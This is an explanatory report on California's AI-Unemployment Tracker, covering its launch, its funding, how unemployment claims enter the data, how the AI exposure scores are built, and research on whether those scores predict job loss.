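# The California AI-Unemployment Tracker and how it measures job loss linked to AI

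## What California launched and why

The California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT) is a public online dashboard that sorts the state's unemployment insurance claims by how much of the work in each claimant's former occupation artificial intelligence (AI) could do or already does. It went online on 25 June 2026, with new figures every month. Researchers at the California Policy Lab, a nonpartisan research institute at the University of California, built it with the Employment Development Department (EDD), which runs the state's unemployment insurance. The state wants to use it as an early warning. If employers start replacing people with AI on a large scale, claims from the occupations most exposed to AI should rise, and the increase should appear in the monthly figures soon afterwards.

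Unemployment insurance (UI) pays temporary weekly benefits to people who lose a job through no fault of their own and who earned enough beforehand to qualify. California pays up to half of a worker's former weekly earnings, capped at $450 a week, for up to 26 weeks, according to *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, the report released with the tracker (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026). An initial claim is the application that starts a spell of benefits. It is usually a first application, called a new claim. The count also includes additional claims, which reopen an existing claim within its benefit year after someone has returned to work and stopped certifying for benefits for at least a week. One person can therefore be counted more than once in a year.

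The researchers add two scores for AI exposure to these records. AI exposure is the extent to which a large language model could do, or is doing, an occupation's tasks. Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude; they learn from large amounts of text and produce text or computer code on request. Customer service representatives and software developers score high, while heavy truck drivers and nursing assistants score low. The potential exposure score rates what language models could speed up, and the observed exposure score draws on what people use Claude for, but neither is a forecast of job loss.

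The charts use November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public, as their dividing line. Hyman and colleagues treat the release as the turning point for adoption, and many of their graphs set claims in that month to 100 and show other months relative to it. The date is convenient but slightly awkward, since employers did not all adopt the technology that month. The researchers also drop March 2020 through January 2022 from the trend charts because claims were extraordinarily high during the pandemic. That leaves less than a year of ordinary data immediately before ChatGPT's release, plus the years before the pandemic.

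### What a user sees

The same dashboard is on both the lab's website and the state's. The California Employment Development Department publishes the state's version under the title *AI and the Labor Market*. There, users can view the number of initial claims, the share of claims from high-, moderate- and low-exposure occupations, or the average exposure score of the people who filed. They can break down each measure by age, education, gender, race and ethnicity, industry and region. The underlying table is free to download and draws on records going back to January 2017.

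The tracker assigns claimants to regions by where they live, even if they worked elsewhere. California plans its job services in 14 regions, and the technical appendix to the report by Hyman and colleagues lists the counties in each. San Francisco and Santa Clara are in the Bay–Peninsula region, but Alameda County is in the East Bay, so a programmer who commuted from Oakland to a San Francisco office counts in the East Bay. Industry means the sector of the last employer, which is unknown for some claimants. The age chart omits claimants aged 16 to 25 and those over 65 because their numbers are small and fluctuate. The spreadsheet includes both groups, which is useful because much of the research on AI and jobs concerns entry-level workers.

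With each release of the *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026), the California Policy Lab posts a short note on how high-exposure claims changed and whether the change is unusual. In the latest update, for October 2026, the lab reported about 49,800 such claims based on the potential score, as a seasonally adjusted three-month average. Counts for past months can still change as late and amended claims come in, and EDD's confidentiality rules keep very small groups out of the table.

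### The order and the launch

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *Executive Order N-6-26* on 21 May 2026. Most of its fourteen numbered paragraphs direct agencies to work on reviews, recommendations and programmes on subjects from severance pay to job training. Paragraph 7 required the Employment Development Department (EDD) to launch a dashboard within 90 days, by 19 August, "showing AI's impacts on employment across various sectors", using unemployment insurance data. Newsom also allowed the department to consult leading AI labs that had published related data.

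Those two sentences are the only ones on the subject. They don't mention exposure scores, monthly updates or the California Policy Lab, and they don't require anyone to keep the dashboard running once it exists. The Policy Lab and EDD have committed to the monthly updates, and their published schedule currently ends on 14 January 2027 with the figures for December. The remark about AI labs is reflected in the finished dashboard. A team of OpenAI and academic researchers developed the potential score, and the observed score comes from Anthropic's records of how people use Claude, so both scores come at least partly from companies that sell the technology.

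The tracker launched on 25 June, 35 days after the order was signed and well ahead of the deadline. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom announced it that day in *California becomes the first state to launch a tool to monitor* (2026) and presented it as a product of the order. Some accounts mistakenly date the launch to July, probably because of a later state announcement. On 24 July, the scheduled date for the first monthly update (the June figures), the state's labor agency posted the California Employment Development Department's *Introducing The Nation’s First AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026), which said the department was "excited to announce the launch" of the tool, although it had been public for a month. Three days later, Allwork.Space's *California Launches First State AI-Unemployment Tracker To Monitor Workforce Disruption* (2026) also described the tracker as new.

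The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, in *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026), listed the dashboard among several measures to fill gaps in what the state knows about AI and work. A few days before the launch, Michael Bernick, a former director of EDD, told Axios (2026) that "we just don't know" what AI is doing to jobs. The California Policy Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions about the California AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026) gives a similar explanation, stating that reports of AI layoffs had become common and that public discussion had run ahead of the evidence. Knowing which groups are losing work would also help the state decide where to send retraining, job-search help and advice on health coverage.

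Governor Newsom also faced political pressure, which gave him reasons to want a dashboard quickly, regardless of what it would show. California had the highest unemployment rate of any state at the time and is home to many of the companies that build advanced AI, according to Insurance Journal's *California Government Launches AI Job Loss Tracker as Layoff Fears Grow* (2026). The article adds that observers widely expect Newsom to run for president in 2028. Some of those AI companies had been warning that their products could make most white-collar jobs obsolete.

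### Who built it, and with whose money

Thirty-five days is fast for a state dashboard, but the research behind it began before the order. The funding is the best evidence of this. Hyman and colleagues acknowledge grants from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and the Russell Sage Foundation. The Sloan Foundation (2025) awarded $1,635,867 in 2025 to Carnegie Mellon University, where Christophe Combemale coordinates a large team studying AI and the labor market. As part of that project, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) use 20 years of California UI records to study how AI adoption affects employment and wages. The foundation does not say how much of the award went to UCLA.

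The Russell Sage grant appears to be the $179,417 award described in the Russell Sage Foundation's *Using Longitudinal Worker and Firm Data to Measure the Impact*. That award went to Till von Wachter, the UCLA economist who directs the lab's site there, for a study of AI, science and engineering workers in California, also over 20 years. The foundation does not date the award. The grant number in the tracker report begins with 2510, which may well stand for October 2025, but that is a guess.

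The grants show that the wider research came first, but neither foundation's description mentions a tracker of California claims, so the grants don't show when work on the dashboard began. The bookmarks in the published PDF still carry headings from an earlier version, which call the tool the "California AI-UI Tracker" and give a statewide finding "Through February 2026", where the final text has May. Under the lab's later schedule, each month's figures come out two to four weeks after the month ends, so a draft that stopped at February most likely dates from March or April, before Newsom signed the order. If so, work on the tracker was already under way when the governor's order set a deadline for it.

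The team came out of a broader California Policy Lab programme, *AI and the Future of Work*, which aims to find out whether workers displaced by AI get new jobs at comparable pay. Ben Hyman, a senior researcher at the lab, and von Wachter jointly lead the project. The project's other two named researchers, Roozbeh Moghadam and Swapnil Motghare, also co-wrote the tracker report, which has seven authors.

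EDD's Labor Market Information Division holds the claims records and gives the lab access to tabulations from them, under an agreement on privacy and permitted uses. The lab devised the method and did all the calculations. It also takes responsibility for any errors, and the research report does not represent the views of the EDD division. The tool is on a state website, but the state has disclaimed responsibility for calculating its numbers. The launch-day press release, the California Policy Lab's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tool Linking AI Exposure to Unemployment Insurance Trends* (2026), lists the governor's office as a third partner, whereas Hyman and colleagues describe a partnership of two, the lab and EDD. The office's visible contributions are the order and the announcement.

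The James Irvine Foundation and the Woven Foundation also give the lab general support. The report's acknowledgements list no payment from the state. The nearly $750,000 mentioned in the state's announcements of the tracker went to the California Workforce Association for a strategy on AI and job training.

### The claim to be first

Newsom's office calls the tracker the first tool in the nation to track trends in AI-related job loss. That broad claim is doubtful because New York began asking employers in 2025 whether AI was among the reasons for the layoffs they report. Connecticut had passed a similar measure by the time California's tracker came out. New York's question appears on its WARN notices, named after the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act, which federal and state law require larger employers to file before a mass layoff. Insurance Journal reports that more than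 160 companies filed notices in New York in the question's first year, and none attributed its cuts to AI.

Hyman and colleagues make the narrower, more defensible claim that California is the first state to track UI claims by AI exposure as they come in. Academic researchers had already matched state unemployment records to exposure scores, but those studies covered past years. California added a monitor that the state keeps up to date and anyone can open.

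New York asks employers why jobs were lost and relies on them to answer honestly, while California instead infers what it can from the kind of job that was lost.

### An occupation, but no reason

The central difficulty with the tracker is inferring AI-related job loss from claim records. Each record lists an occupation, which the claimant picks from a drop-down menu and nobody verifies, but it doesn't show whether AI played a part in the job loss. A customer service representative's claim counts as high-exposure whether her employer installed a chatbot, lost its biggest client or moved the call centre to Arizona. A truck driver's claim counts as low-exposure even if a self-driving truck took over the route, because the exposure scores cover only language models.

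The California Policy Lab states that neither the tracker nor any existing dataset can determine whether AI caused a particular layoff. EDD tells users to treat the figures as a descriptive signal, not as causal evidence.

Other descriptions of the tracker have been less precise. *California Launches Tracker for AI-Related Job Losses* (2026), in The Sacramento Bee, said the dashboard would provide data on workers claiming unemployment insurance "and whether AI played a role", but the dashboard cannot show whether AI played a role. Newsom's order called for a dashboard of AI's "impacts", and his office later announced that the data "does demonstrate impacts" on workers in highly exposed jobs. The evidence is a rise in claims among some groups, chiefly college graduates and Bay Area workers in exposed occupations. Total claims statewide showed no such rise. Hyman and colleagues report the same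 increases but write that they cannot conclusively attribute them to AI alone.

Jeffrey Wenger, a senior economist at the research organisation RAND, said in Route Fifty's *California has started to track AI-related job loss* (2026) that people see AI taking on data entry or drafting messages, "and then we immediately interpret that as resulting in reduced employment". He said lingering disruption from the pandemic was another likely source of the higher claims, and advised policymakers against drawing strong links between AI and the tracker's results.

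## From layoff to claim: who is counted

The tracker includes a layoff only if the worker applies for unemployment insurance (UI) and gives an occupation. Suppose a technical writer lives in Long Beach and earns $104,000 a year at a software company in Irvine. She loses her job on Friday 26 June 2026 and applies for benefits the following Monday.

### One worker's path into the data

To qualify for unemployment benefits, the writer must be fully or partly out of work through no fault of her own, able to work, and looking for a job every week, according to the California Employment Development Department's *Unemployment Eligibility Requirements*. People who resign need a good reason, and if someone is fired, the employer must prove any misconduct.

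She also needs enough earnings in a "base period", normally the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters. For a claim that begins in late June 2026, that is calendar year 2025. The California Employment Development Department's *How Unemployment Insurance Benefits Are Computed* gives the minimum as $1,300 in the highest-earning quarter, or $900 in that quarter if earnings for the whole period are at least 1.25 times that quarter's. The writer earned about $26,000 a quarter, well above either minimum.

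Next she picks her occupation from a drop-down list. She may not find a good match, and a colleague with the same job may pick a different entry. Random errors like these put some workers in the wrong exposure group, which makes a real difference between the groups look smaller. A change in how people describe their jobs would be worse, because it could look like a trend in layoffs. The lab leaves out the small share of claims with no occupation code.

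The writer also supplies most of the other details herself. She gives her date of birth, education, gender (the form offers only male and female) and race or ethnicity. Her industry comes from information the employer reports. Her home address puts the claim in the Los Angeles Basin region.

The California Policy Lab assigns each claim to the month in which its week ends. The writer's week ended on Saturday 4 July, so she counts as a July claim even though she lost her job and applied in June. The lab scheduled the July figures for 13 August, nearly seven weeks after her layoff. The rule also gives some months more weeks of claims than others. May 2026 had five Saturdays and June had four. The three-month moving average evens out most of this difference, but it still affects single-month figures.

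Her application is a new claim. Suppose she then takes a temporary job in September, stops certifying for benefits, and reopens her claim when the job ends in November. The reopened claim is an additional claim, so the tracker counts two initial claims from one person. If she loses another job after her benefit year has run out, she must file a new claim. The forms she sends every two weeks to keep her benefits are not counted.

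Additional claims can distort comparisons because some kinds of work start and stop more often than others. In the Bay Area, claims from high-exposure jobs were unusually low relative to those from low-exposure jobs for much of 2022. Hyman and colleagues think the likely reason is that the low-exposure group filed a larger number of additional claims.

An initial claim doesn't always lead to a payment, either. Bell, Hedin and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Equity and Improving Measurement in the U.S. Unemployment System*, counted 2.7 million initial claims for regular UI in California between March and October 2021 but only 1.9 million people entering the system, so initial claims overstated the number of people by 42%. That was during the pandemic, and the gap may be smaller now. The California Policy Lab, which published the research, developed an alternative measure based on payments,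 but the tracker uses initial claims, probably because they are available sooner.

A row missing from the spreadsheet may represent a handful of claims withheld under the confidentiality rules. Changes between releases don't always come from late or amended claims. In its September note, the lab put the three-month average of high-exposure claims at about 49,900 on the potential score, but in its October note it gave the September figure as about 50,500. Only the October note uses seasonally adjusted numbers, which could explain the difference.

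### What a well-paid worker gains by filing

Half of the writer's weekly pay would be $1,000, but the cap cuts her benefit to $450, less than a quarter of her pay. Over 26 weeks she can collect at most $11,700. Anyone who made more than $900 a week, or about $47,000 a year, is capped at the same $450. For someone who earned $200,000 a year, that is less than 12% of weekly pay.

In return, she has to serve an unpaid waiting week, certify every two weeks and keep looking for work. Most claimants also have to post a résumé on CalJOBS, the state's job site. *Barriers to Benefits* (McQuillan and Moore, 2026), a study of UI claims in Washington State, estimates that job seekers there find the work-search rules as burdensome as losing about $200 a week. This is only a rough guide to California, because Washington requires three search activities a week and the workers in the study earned far less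 than the writer. Still, $200 is large compared with $450, and someone who expects a job offer within a month might reasonably decide not to file a claim.

Severance pay doesn't legally prevent a laid-off worker from collecting unemployment insurance (UI) benefits. The California Supreme Court ruled in 1965 that severance is not wages for UI purposes, and a state appeals court ruled the same way in 1980 on severance paid in instalments. Both cases are in the California Employment Development Department's *Total and Partial Unemployment TPU 460.35*, a section of its legal guide. If the employer has a severance plan for a group of employees, a laid-off writer could receive three months' severance on Friday and file on Monday without losing any benefits.

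Some exit packages delay a claim. According to the California Employment Development Department's *Total and Partial Unemployment TPU 460.39*, continued pay counts as wages if the worker also keeps earning all of her service credits, such as vacation, sick leave and seniority. If the writer received twelve weeks of pay on those terms, she could not collect benefits until late September, and her June layoff would probably show up as a September claim. Pay in lieu of notice also counts as wages if she was entitled to notice. The department's *Total and Partial Unemployment TPU 460.37* makes an exception for money that employers pay because they failed to give a required WARN notice.

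It is harder to say how often severance leads people not to file. McQuillan and Moore left out workers who earned more than $40 an hour, along with several high-paying industries including information and finance, on the assumption that these workers are more likely to get by on savings or severance. That is sensible, but the study didn't test it. The exclusions also mean we can't learn much about software developers from the results.

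### The people who never appear

Many people who lose work never file for unemployment insurance (UI). The best evidence on their reasons is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Characteristics of Unemployment Insurance Applicants and Benefit Recipients* (2023), which uses a national household survey from February and May 2022. It covers unemployed people who had worked in the previous 12 months, including some who had quit. Among those who hadn't applied, 55% said it was because they thought they were ineligible. 17% said they expected to start a job soon, about 5% said they didn't need the money or didn't want the hassle, and fewer than 3% said they didn't know about UI or how to apply.

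Lack of information may matter more than that 3% suggests. McQuillan and Moore studied about 50,000 people in Washington who had probably lost a job and hadn't applied for UI, and sent letters about the program to roughly four-fifths of them. The letters raised the application rate by 1.4 percentage points, or 85%, even though 59% of the sample had received UI before. The share who received benefits rose by only 0.4 points, because many of the extra applicants were turned down. A similar campaign in California could therefore raise the tracker's numbers without any additional layoffs.

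People who leave the labor force drop out of the data because they no longer meet the requirement to look for work. The programme generally doesn't cover self-employed people, including gig workers. A freelance translator who loses her clients to machine translation, for example, has no employer to lay her off. However, EDD encourages people to apply if they think a company has wrongly classified them as contractors.

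Immigration status excludes other workers. According to the California Employment Development Department's *FAQs*, claimants need valid immigration status and permission to work both when they earned their wages and in every week they claim. Undocumented workers are therefore ineligible. An engineer whose visa depends on a single employer may become ineligible as soon as the job ends, which could matter in the technology industry.

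Some people, many of them young, haven't earned enough to qualify. Full-time workers usually meet the $1,300 threshold, but their wages may be too recent to count. Suppose a graduate starts her first job on 1 April 2026 at $80,000 a year and loses it on 26 June. She has earned about $19,000, all of it in a quarter that hasn't finished. If she applies the following Monday, she has no wages in either the standard base period or the alternative one, which covers the last four completed quarters. If she applies a week later, the quarter is complete and she qualifies. Graduates who can't find a first job have no claim to file.

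### Which workers file

The California Employment Development Department (2026) counted 346,151 people certifying for UI benefits in a sample week in July 2026, while about 1,006,500 Californians were unemployed. The resulting share, roughly 34%, is only an approximation because the claims figure isn't seasonally adjusted and some people certify while working part-time. The unemployed also include people who quit or have used up their benefits. According to *Expiration of Pandemic Jobless Programs Caused Unprecedented Drop in Access*, 74% of unemployed Californians were receiving benefits in August 2021, and 26% a month after the pandemic programmes ended. Nationwide, about half of eligible jobless workers claim benefits, according to research that McQuillan and Moore cite.

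California has no comparable current figures by age, education or pay. The California Policy Lab is studying how take-up differs between groups of workers. Its *Increased Take-Up of Unemployment Insurance Benefits in California During the Pandemic* reports a preliminary finding that take-up more than doubled during the pandemic, and lists the full results as forthcoming. For now, this report relies on the national survey, even though it predates ChatGPT. Overall, 26% of the people it covered had applied.

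| Unemployed people who had worked in the past year, US, 2022 | Share who had applied for UI |
|---|---|
| Ages 16 to 24 | 8% |
| Ages 25 to 54 | 31% |
| Ages 55 and over | 35% |
| High school diploma, no college (25 and over) | 36% |
| Some college or associate degree (25 and over) | 38% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher (25 and over) | 23% |
| Management, business and financial jobs | 39% |
| Office and administrative support jobs | 32% |
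| Professional jobs | 16% |

The figures for office work are mixed. Managers and finance workers were more than twice as likely to apply for unemployment benefits as professionals, a group that includes teachers and nurses as well as programmers. The survey included too few unemployed information-industry workers for the Bureau of Labor Statistics to publish a rate for them. The table also includes people who quit, only 11% of whom applied. Graduates may have a low rate partly because more of them quit, or because they find new jobs sooner.

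The survey has no breakdown by pay, but other evidence suggests that better-paid workers are no less likely to claim benefits. In Washington, take-up was already higher among high-wage workers before the experiment's letters went out. Bell and colleagues found that a larger share of the unemployed received benefits in California's richer counties during the pandemic. Neither result applies easily to a software developer in California, because Washington paid up to $1,019 a week at the time of the experiment, more than double California's cap, and a county average doesn't show which residents filed. There was also some reluctance among higher-wage workers in the experiment, since a message stressing that workers earn their benefits through their jobs increased applications mainly in that group.

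### Does a 30.3% share answer the sceptics?

The tracker has plenty of claims from high-exposure occupations to work with. These occupations accounted for 30.3% of initial claims in California in 2023–25 using the potential score, and 38% using the observed score. Hyman and colleagues cite the first figure in response to the concern that the tracker could miss layoffs linked to AI if exposed professionals rarely file.

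But the share of claims from high-exposure occupations doesn't show what fraction of laid-off workers in those occupations file. Suppose 200 eligible people lose their jobs and 100 file, 30 of them from high-exposure occupations, so the high-exposure share of claims is 30%. If 60 of the 200 worked in those occupations, half of those 60 filed, the same rate as everyone else. If 90 did, only a third of them filed, compared with 64% of the others. Distinguishing these cases requires the number of people in exposed occupations who lost their jobs, which claims can't provide because EDD learns a person's occupation from the claim itself. The only filing rate Hyman and colleagues give is an estimate that roughly 58% of affected workers filed after six mass layoffs.

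Many people in the 30.3% don't fit the usual picture of an exposed professional, since about 51% of high-exposure claims came from people without a bachelor's degree. Graduates in high-exposure occupations filed about one in seven of all claims. These figures are consistent with call-centre and office staff filing often and programmers rarely filing.

For an early warning, a low filing rate matters less than an unstable one. If a quarter of laid-off programmers file every year, twice as many layoffs will still produce twice as many claims. But the rate probably changes with the job market. In the national survey, 19% of people who had been unemployed for less than five weeks had applied, compared with 37% of those out of work for 15 to 26 weeks. When hiring slows, more people are out of work long enough to need the money, so claims from exposed occupations could rise even if layoffs did not.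 Hyman and colleagues present claims as a measure of layoffs alone, but slower hiring may affect them too.

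## The first score: what AI could do in each occupation

The tracker's potential exposure score measures what language models could speed up. It comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, a study that Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors released in 2023 and published in final form in 2024. The study's main result estimates that 80% of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed to language models, and 19% have at least half. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the most widely cited estimate of its kind.

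### From tasks to a score

The tasks come from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes what people do in each occupation. Workers and occupational experts rate how important each task is, from 1 to 5, and analysts check the answers. Eloundou's team assessed 19,265 task-occupation pairs across 1,016 occupations, asking whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without making the result worse.

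A pair gets a rating of 1 if the model could do this alone, and 0.5 if it would also need added software, such as a program that searches a company's files. Otherwise it gets 0. The original study also had a class for tasks that depend on understanding images, which counts as 0.5 too, according to Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*

An occupation's potential exposure is the average of its ratings, weighted by importance. If w stands for a task's importance and r for its rating, then for an occupation with n tasks:

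potential exposure = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

In their technical appendix, Hyman and colleagues use illustrative numbers to compare online merchants with gambling cage workers, who exchange chips for cash at a casino.

| Occupation | Task | Importance | Rating | Importance × rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online merchant | Record sales | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Online merchant | Execute sales | 4 | 1 | 4 |
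| Cage worker | Record sales | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Cage worker | Execute sales | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Cage worker | Log phone calls | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The merchant's score is 9 ÷ 9 = 1, and the cage worker's is 7.5 ÷ 15 = 0.5. The appendix attributes the lower score to physical work such as handing over chips, although in these numbers the phone log lowers it more.

The weights don't affect either result, because the merchant's ratings are all 1 and the cage worker's tasks are all equally important. If the phone log had an importance of only 2, the cage worker's score would rise to 7.5 ÷ 12, or about 0.63.

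A score of 0.5 can describe very different jobs. A chatbot might speed up half the tasks and be useless for the rest, or it might speed up all of them, but only with software the employer doesn't have. The score also isn't a share of working time. Pilots would presumably rate emergency landings as very important, even though they rarely make them.

Giving software-dependent tasks half credit is also a choice, and Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle it. They calculated that 36.2 million US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5 with half credit, compared with 5.5 million with no credit and 74.1 million with full credit. The tracker is less sensitive to this choice than such a headcount, because it sets its cut-off (0.49) by ranking claims. Changing the credit would mainly change which occupations count as highly exposed.

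### Whose ratings the tracker uses

According to Hyman and colleagues, human annotators rated each pair and ChatGPT gave an independent assessment. The majority determined the final rating, and ChatGPT broke any ties.

Other researchers describe the same data differently. According to *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), the published dataset contains one series of scores assigned by GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in early 2023, and a separate series assigned by people. Mouchel and colleagues also treat the standard scores as GPT-4's judgements.

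The tracker's figures appear to be from the GPT-4 series. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) gives a range of 0 to 0.84 for the occupation scores, which probably refers to the human ratings. But the tracker's top ten occupations all score at least 0.88, and mathematicians score 1. One of the ten, labeled "Media and Communication Workers" in the appendix, has the code 23-2091, which means court reporters in the 2010 official classification. Its score of 0.958 rounds to the 0.96 that Mouchel and colleagues give court reporters in the GPT-4 series.

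The two accounts may be more compatible than they look. If one person and one model rate a task, and the model breaks every tie, the result is always the model's rating. Either way, the potential score seems to consist mostly of one AI model's ratings of what AI models can do.

*Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) reports that people and GPT-4 agreed on 66% of the 2,087 work activities that both rated. These activities are broader than the individual tasks, of which GPT-4 rated 13.5% as 1 and 41.4% as 0.5. Two raters who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree about 39% of the time, so the actual agreement is clearly better than chance.

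There is a smaller inconsistency in the task weights. Mouchel and colleagues write that the original study weighted tasks by whether O\*NET lists them as core or supplemental, but *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* describes equal weights and adds that the choice made little difference. The tracker weights tasks by importance, which gives almost the same result, at least for court reporters.

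### Half the time is not half the jobs

Suppose a company employs 10 technical writers who produce 100 manuals a year. They spend half their time drafting and the other half interviewing engineers and checking facts. A language model halves the drafting time and changes nothing else, so each manual takes 75% as much work as before.

If customers still want 100 manuals, the company needs 7.5 writers. If manuals become cheaper and orders rise to 133, it needs 10, the same as before. At 160 manuals, it needs 12. The exposure score is the same in all three cases because it depends only on the tasks. The effect on jobs depends on how strongly demand responds to lower prices, which economists call the elasticity of demand. If AI halved the time for every task in a job, orders would have to double to keep everyone employed.

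Employment and unemployment claims don't have to move in opposite directions either. The company could reach 7.5 writers by not replacing people who leave, and nobody would file a claim. Or it could lay off five writers and hire seven who are better with the new software, so that employment and claims both rise. In *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025) use bank tellers and cash machines to illustrate how new workers who complement a technology can replace existing ones even while an occupation grows.

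The effect on workers also depends on which tasks AI takes over. Lund and colleagues describe a study by Klein Teeselink and Carey, who used job postings from 39 countries and the Eloundou scores. Postings in highly exposed occupations fell by 6.1% overall, but automation predicted stagnant wages and job losses only when it took away the more expert parts of a job, not when it left workers with those parts. Two occupations can have the same potential score even if AI takes over the more expert tasks in one and the less expert tasks in the other.

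The order of tasks could matter too. Lund and colleagues summarise another study, by Demirer and colleagues, that models work as a chain of steps. AI is more useful when it can do several steps in a row, because nobody has to hand work back and forth. An average of separate task ratings doesn't capture this.

### Ratings from 2023

Eloundou's team rated the tasks when GPT-4 was new. Companies now sell agents, AI systems that use a browser and other software to carry out long jobs. The Remote Labor Index tests them on 240 real freelance projects, which took human professionals a median of 11.5 hours, according to a Chinese news article, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Human reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

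When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The record reached 16.1% by July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a 41.3% success rate for the model.

Part of the progress comes from how testers set up the agents. The July record-holder could spend up to $150 on each project, three times as much as its rivals, and a second agent checked its work. Success on freelance projects doesn't mean AI can replace an employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of its staff. Still, in thirteen months the best result on the index rose from almost nothing to two projects in five, and ratings from 2023 can't reflect that rise.

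This doesn't mean every exposure score should be higher. The index tests whether AI can finish a whole project alone, whereas the 2023 ratings estimate whether it can halve the time a worker spends on one task, which is usually easier. Agents should matter most for the tasks rated 0.5, because the software those tasks lacked may now exist.

Mouchel and colleagues tried to update the ratings. They gave seven openly available AI models a new rubric, written for a 2026 agent that can browse the web and use standard office software. Given only the task and job description, the models produced an average rating of 0.465, compared with 0.348 from GPT-4. When the researchers added news and research passages, facts about working conditions, and an instruction to find the step that takes up most of the time, the average fell to 0.311. So the same models, using the same rubric, rated work as either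 more or less exposed than in 2023, depending on the information and instructions they received.

Some occupations' scores changed a lot. In a version that the researchers also adjusted using data on how people use Claude, paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89. Court reporters, one of the tracker's ten most exposed occupations, fell from 0.96 to 0.21. This comparison can't isolate the effect of three years of AI progress, because the models, rubric and instructions all changed at once. The overall ranking of occupations stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.91 between the old and new rankings.

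Keeping the 2023 rubric and changing only the model doesn't solve the problem. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) did this with three newer models in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* The share of an average job's tasks that AI could affect ranged from 14% to 51%, according to *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, a Northwestern University article about the study. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 rated them much lower. The researchers call the approach circular and warn that rerunning an old rubric on a new model biases the results relative to the original scores.

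A clearer rubric may reduce the differences between models' scores. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), three current models followed different instructions, screening out unsuitable tasks before scoring the rest. Their occupation averages were much closer together, from 29 to 33 out of 100.

Disagreement about how occupations rank matters more for the tracker than disagreement about their scores, and the evidence on ranking conflicts. Northwestern University reports that the rankings in Yin's study barely correlated. Henseke and colleagues compared nine models on British jobs and found rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92, even though the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from less than 0.1% to 38%. They used broader tasks and a lower threshold, a time saving of 25%, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies. The Henseke study suggests that the tracker's order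 of occupations is more trustworthy than any particular score.

However, broad agreement on rankings can hide difficulty in separating similar occupations. A language model can clearly help a proofreader more than a roofer, but it's harder to rank the proofreader against a paralegal. Mouchel and colleagues checked how well GPT-4's ratings separated tasks that people do with Claude from tasks that they don't. Among tasks that GPT-4 had rated at least 0.5, the ratings did little better than chance.

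If the California Policy Lab re-rated occupations every few months, high-exposure claims could rise simply because more occupations had joined the group. Fixed scores avoid this, but an occupation whose tasks AI has learned to do since 2023 can stay in the wrong group indefinitely. The task lists also become outdated. O\*NET updates each occupation only about every five years, according to Frank, Ahn and Moro, so it can be slow to reflect new kinds of work.

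### What exposure scores have predicted

Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* describes exposure scores as conjecture rather than measurement, and cites the California tracker as one example. One way to test the scores is to see whether they predict who loses work.

Frank, Ahn and Moro used monthly unemployment insurance records from every state for 2010 to 2020. For each broad group of occupations, they calculated "unemployment risk", the number of people receiving benefits divided by the number receiving benefits plus the number employed. They then tested about a dozen scores from earlier studies, including some that measured exposure to robots or ordinary software and the Eloundou score for language models.

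No single score explained much of the variation in unemployment risk across occupations, states and months. The best explained 10.7%, and Frey and Osborne's famous 2013 estimate of which jobs computers could take over explained 0.1%. All the scores together explained 29.8%. The researchers' own model, which used education, job skills, state, year and season, explained 57.4% without the exposure scores and 75.5% with them. They conclude that a single score will misrepresent AI's effect on work. The tracker offers two scores, but each chart uses one at a time.

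The result is weaker evidence against the tracker than it seems. The data end two years before ChatGPT, so the study can't show whether the Eloundou score identifies people who lose work to language models. In the combined model, higher language-model exposure was associated with lower unemployment risk, probably because many exposed jobs are office jobs with few layoffs.

Some of the extra 18 percentage points from combining the scores may reflect lasting differences between occupations that have no connection to AI, such as winter layoffs in construction. The records cover only broad groups, such as construction or computer work, and a dozen scores can tell most of these groups apart even though the scores don't change over time.

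*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) extends the unemployment records to October 2025. Workers in exposed occupations had long been much less likely to claim unemployment benefits than other workers. That gap narrowed sharply, starting in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Once the researchers accounted for interest rates, exposure after ChatGPT's release explained almost none of the remaining variation.

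Other studies have found a closer connection. Dominski and Lee, whose work Lund and colleagues summarise, scored occupations with newer models and compared the winter of 2022–23 with the winter of 2024–25. Employment fell and unemployment rose in more exposed occupations. But interest rates were higher in the second winter, which makes it hard to separate their effect from that of AI.

The choice of rating model can change the sign of an estimate. Yin and colleagues estimated the relationship between exposure and employment in US counties. It was negative and statistically significant with one model's scores, but slightly positive and not significant with another's.

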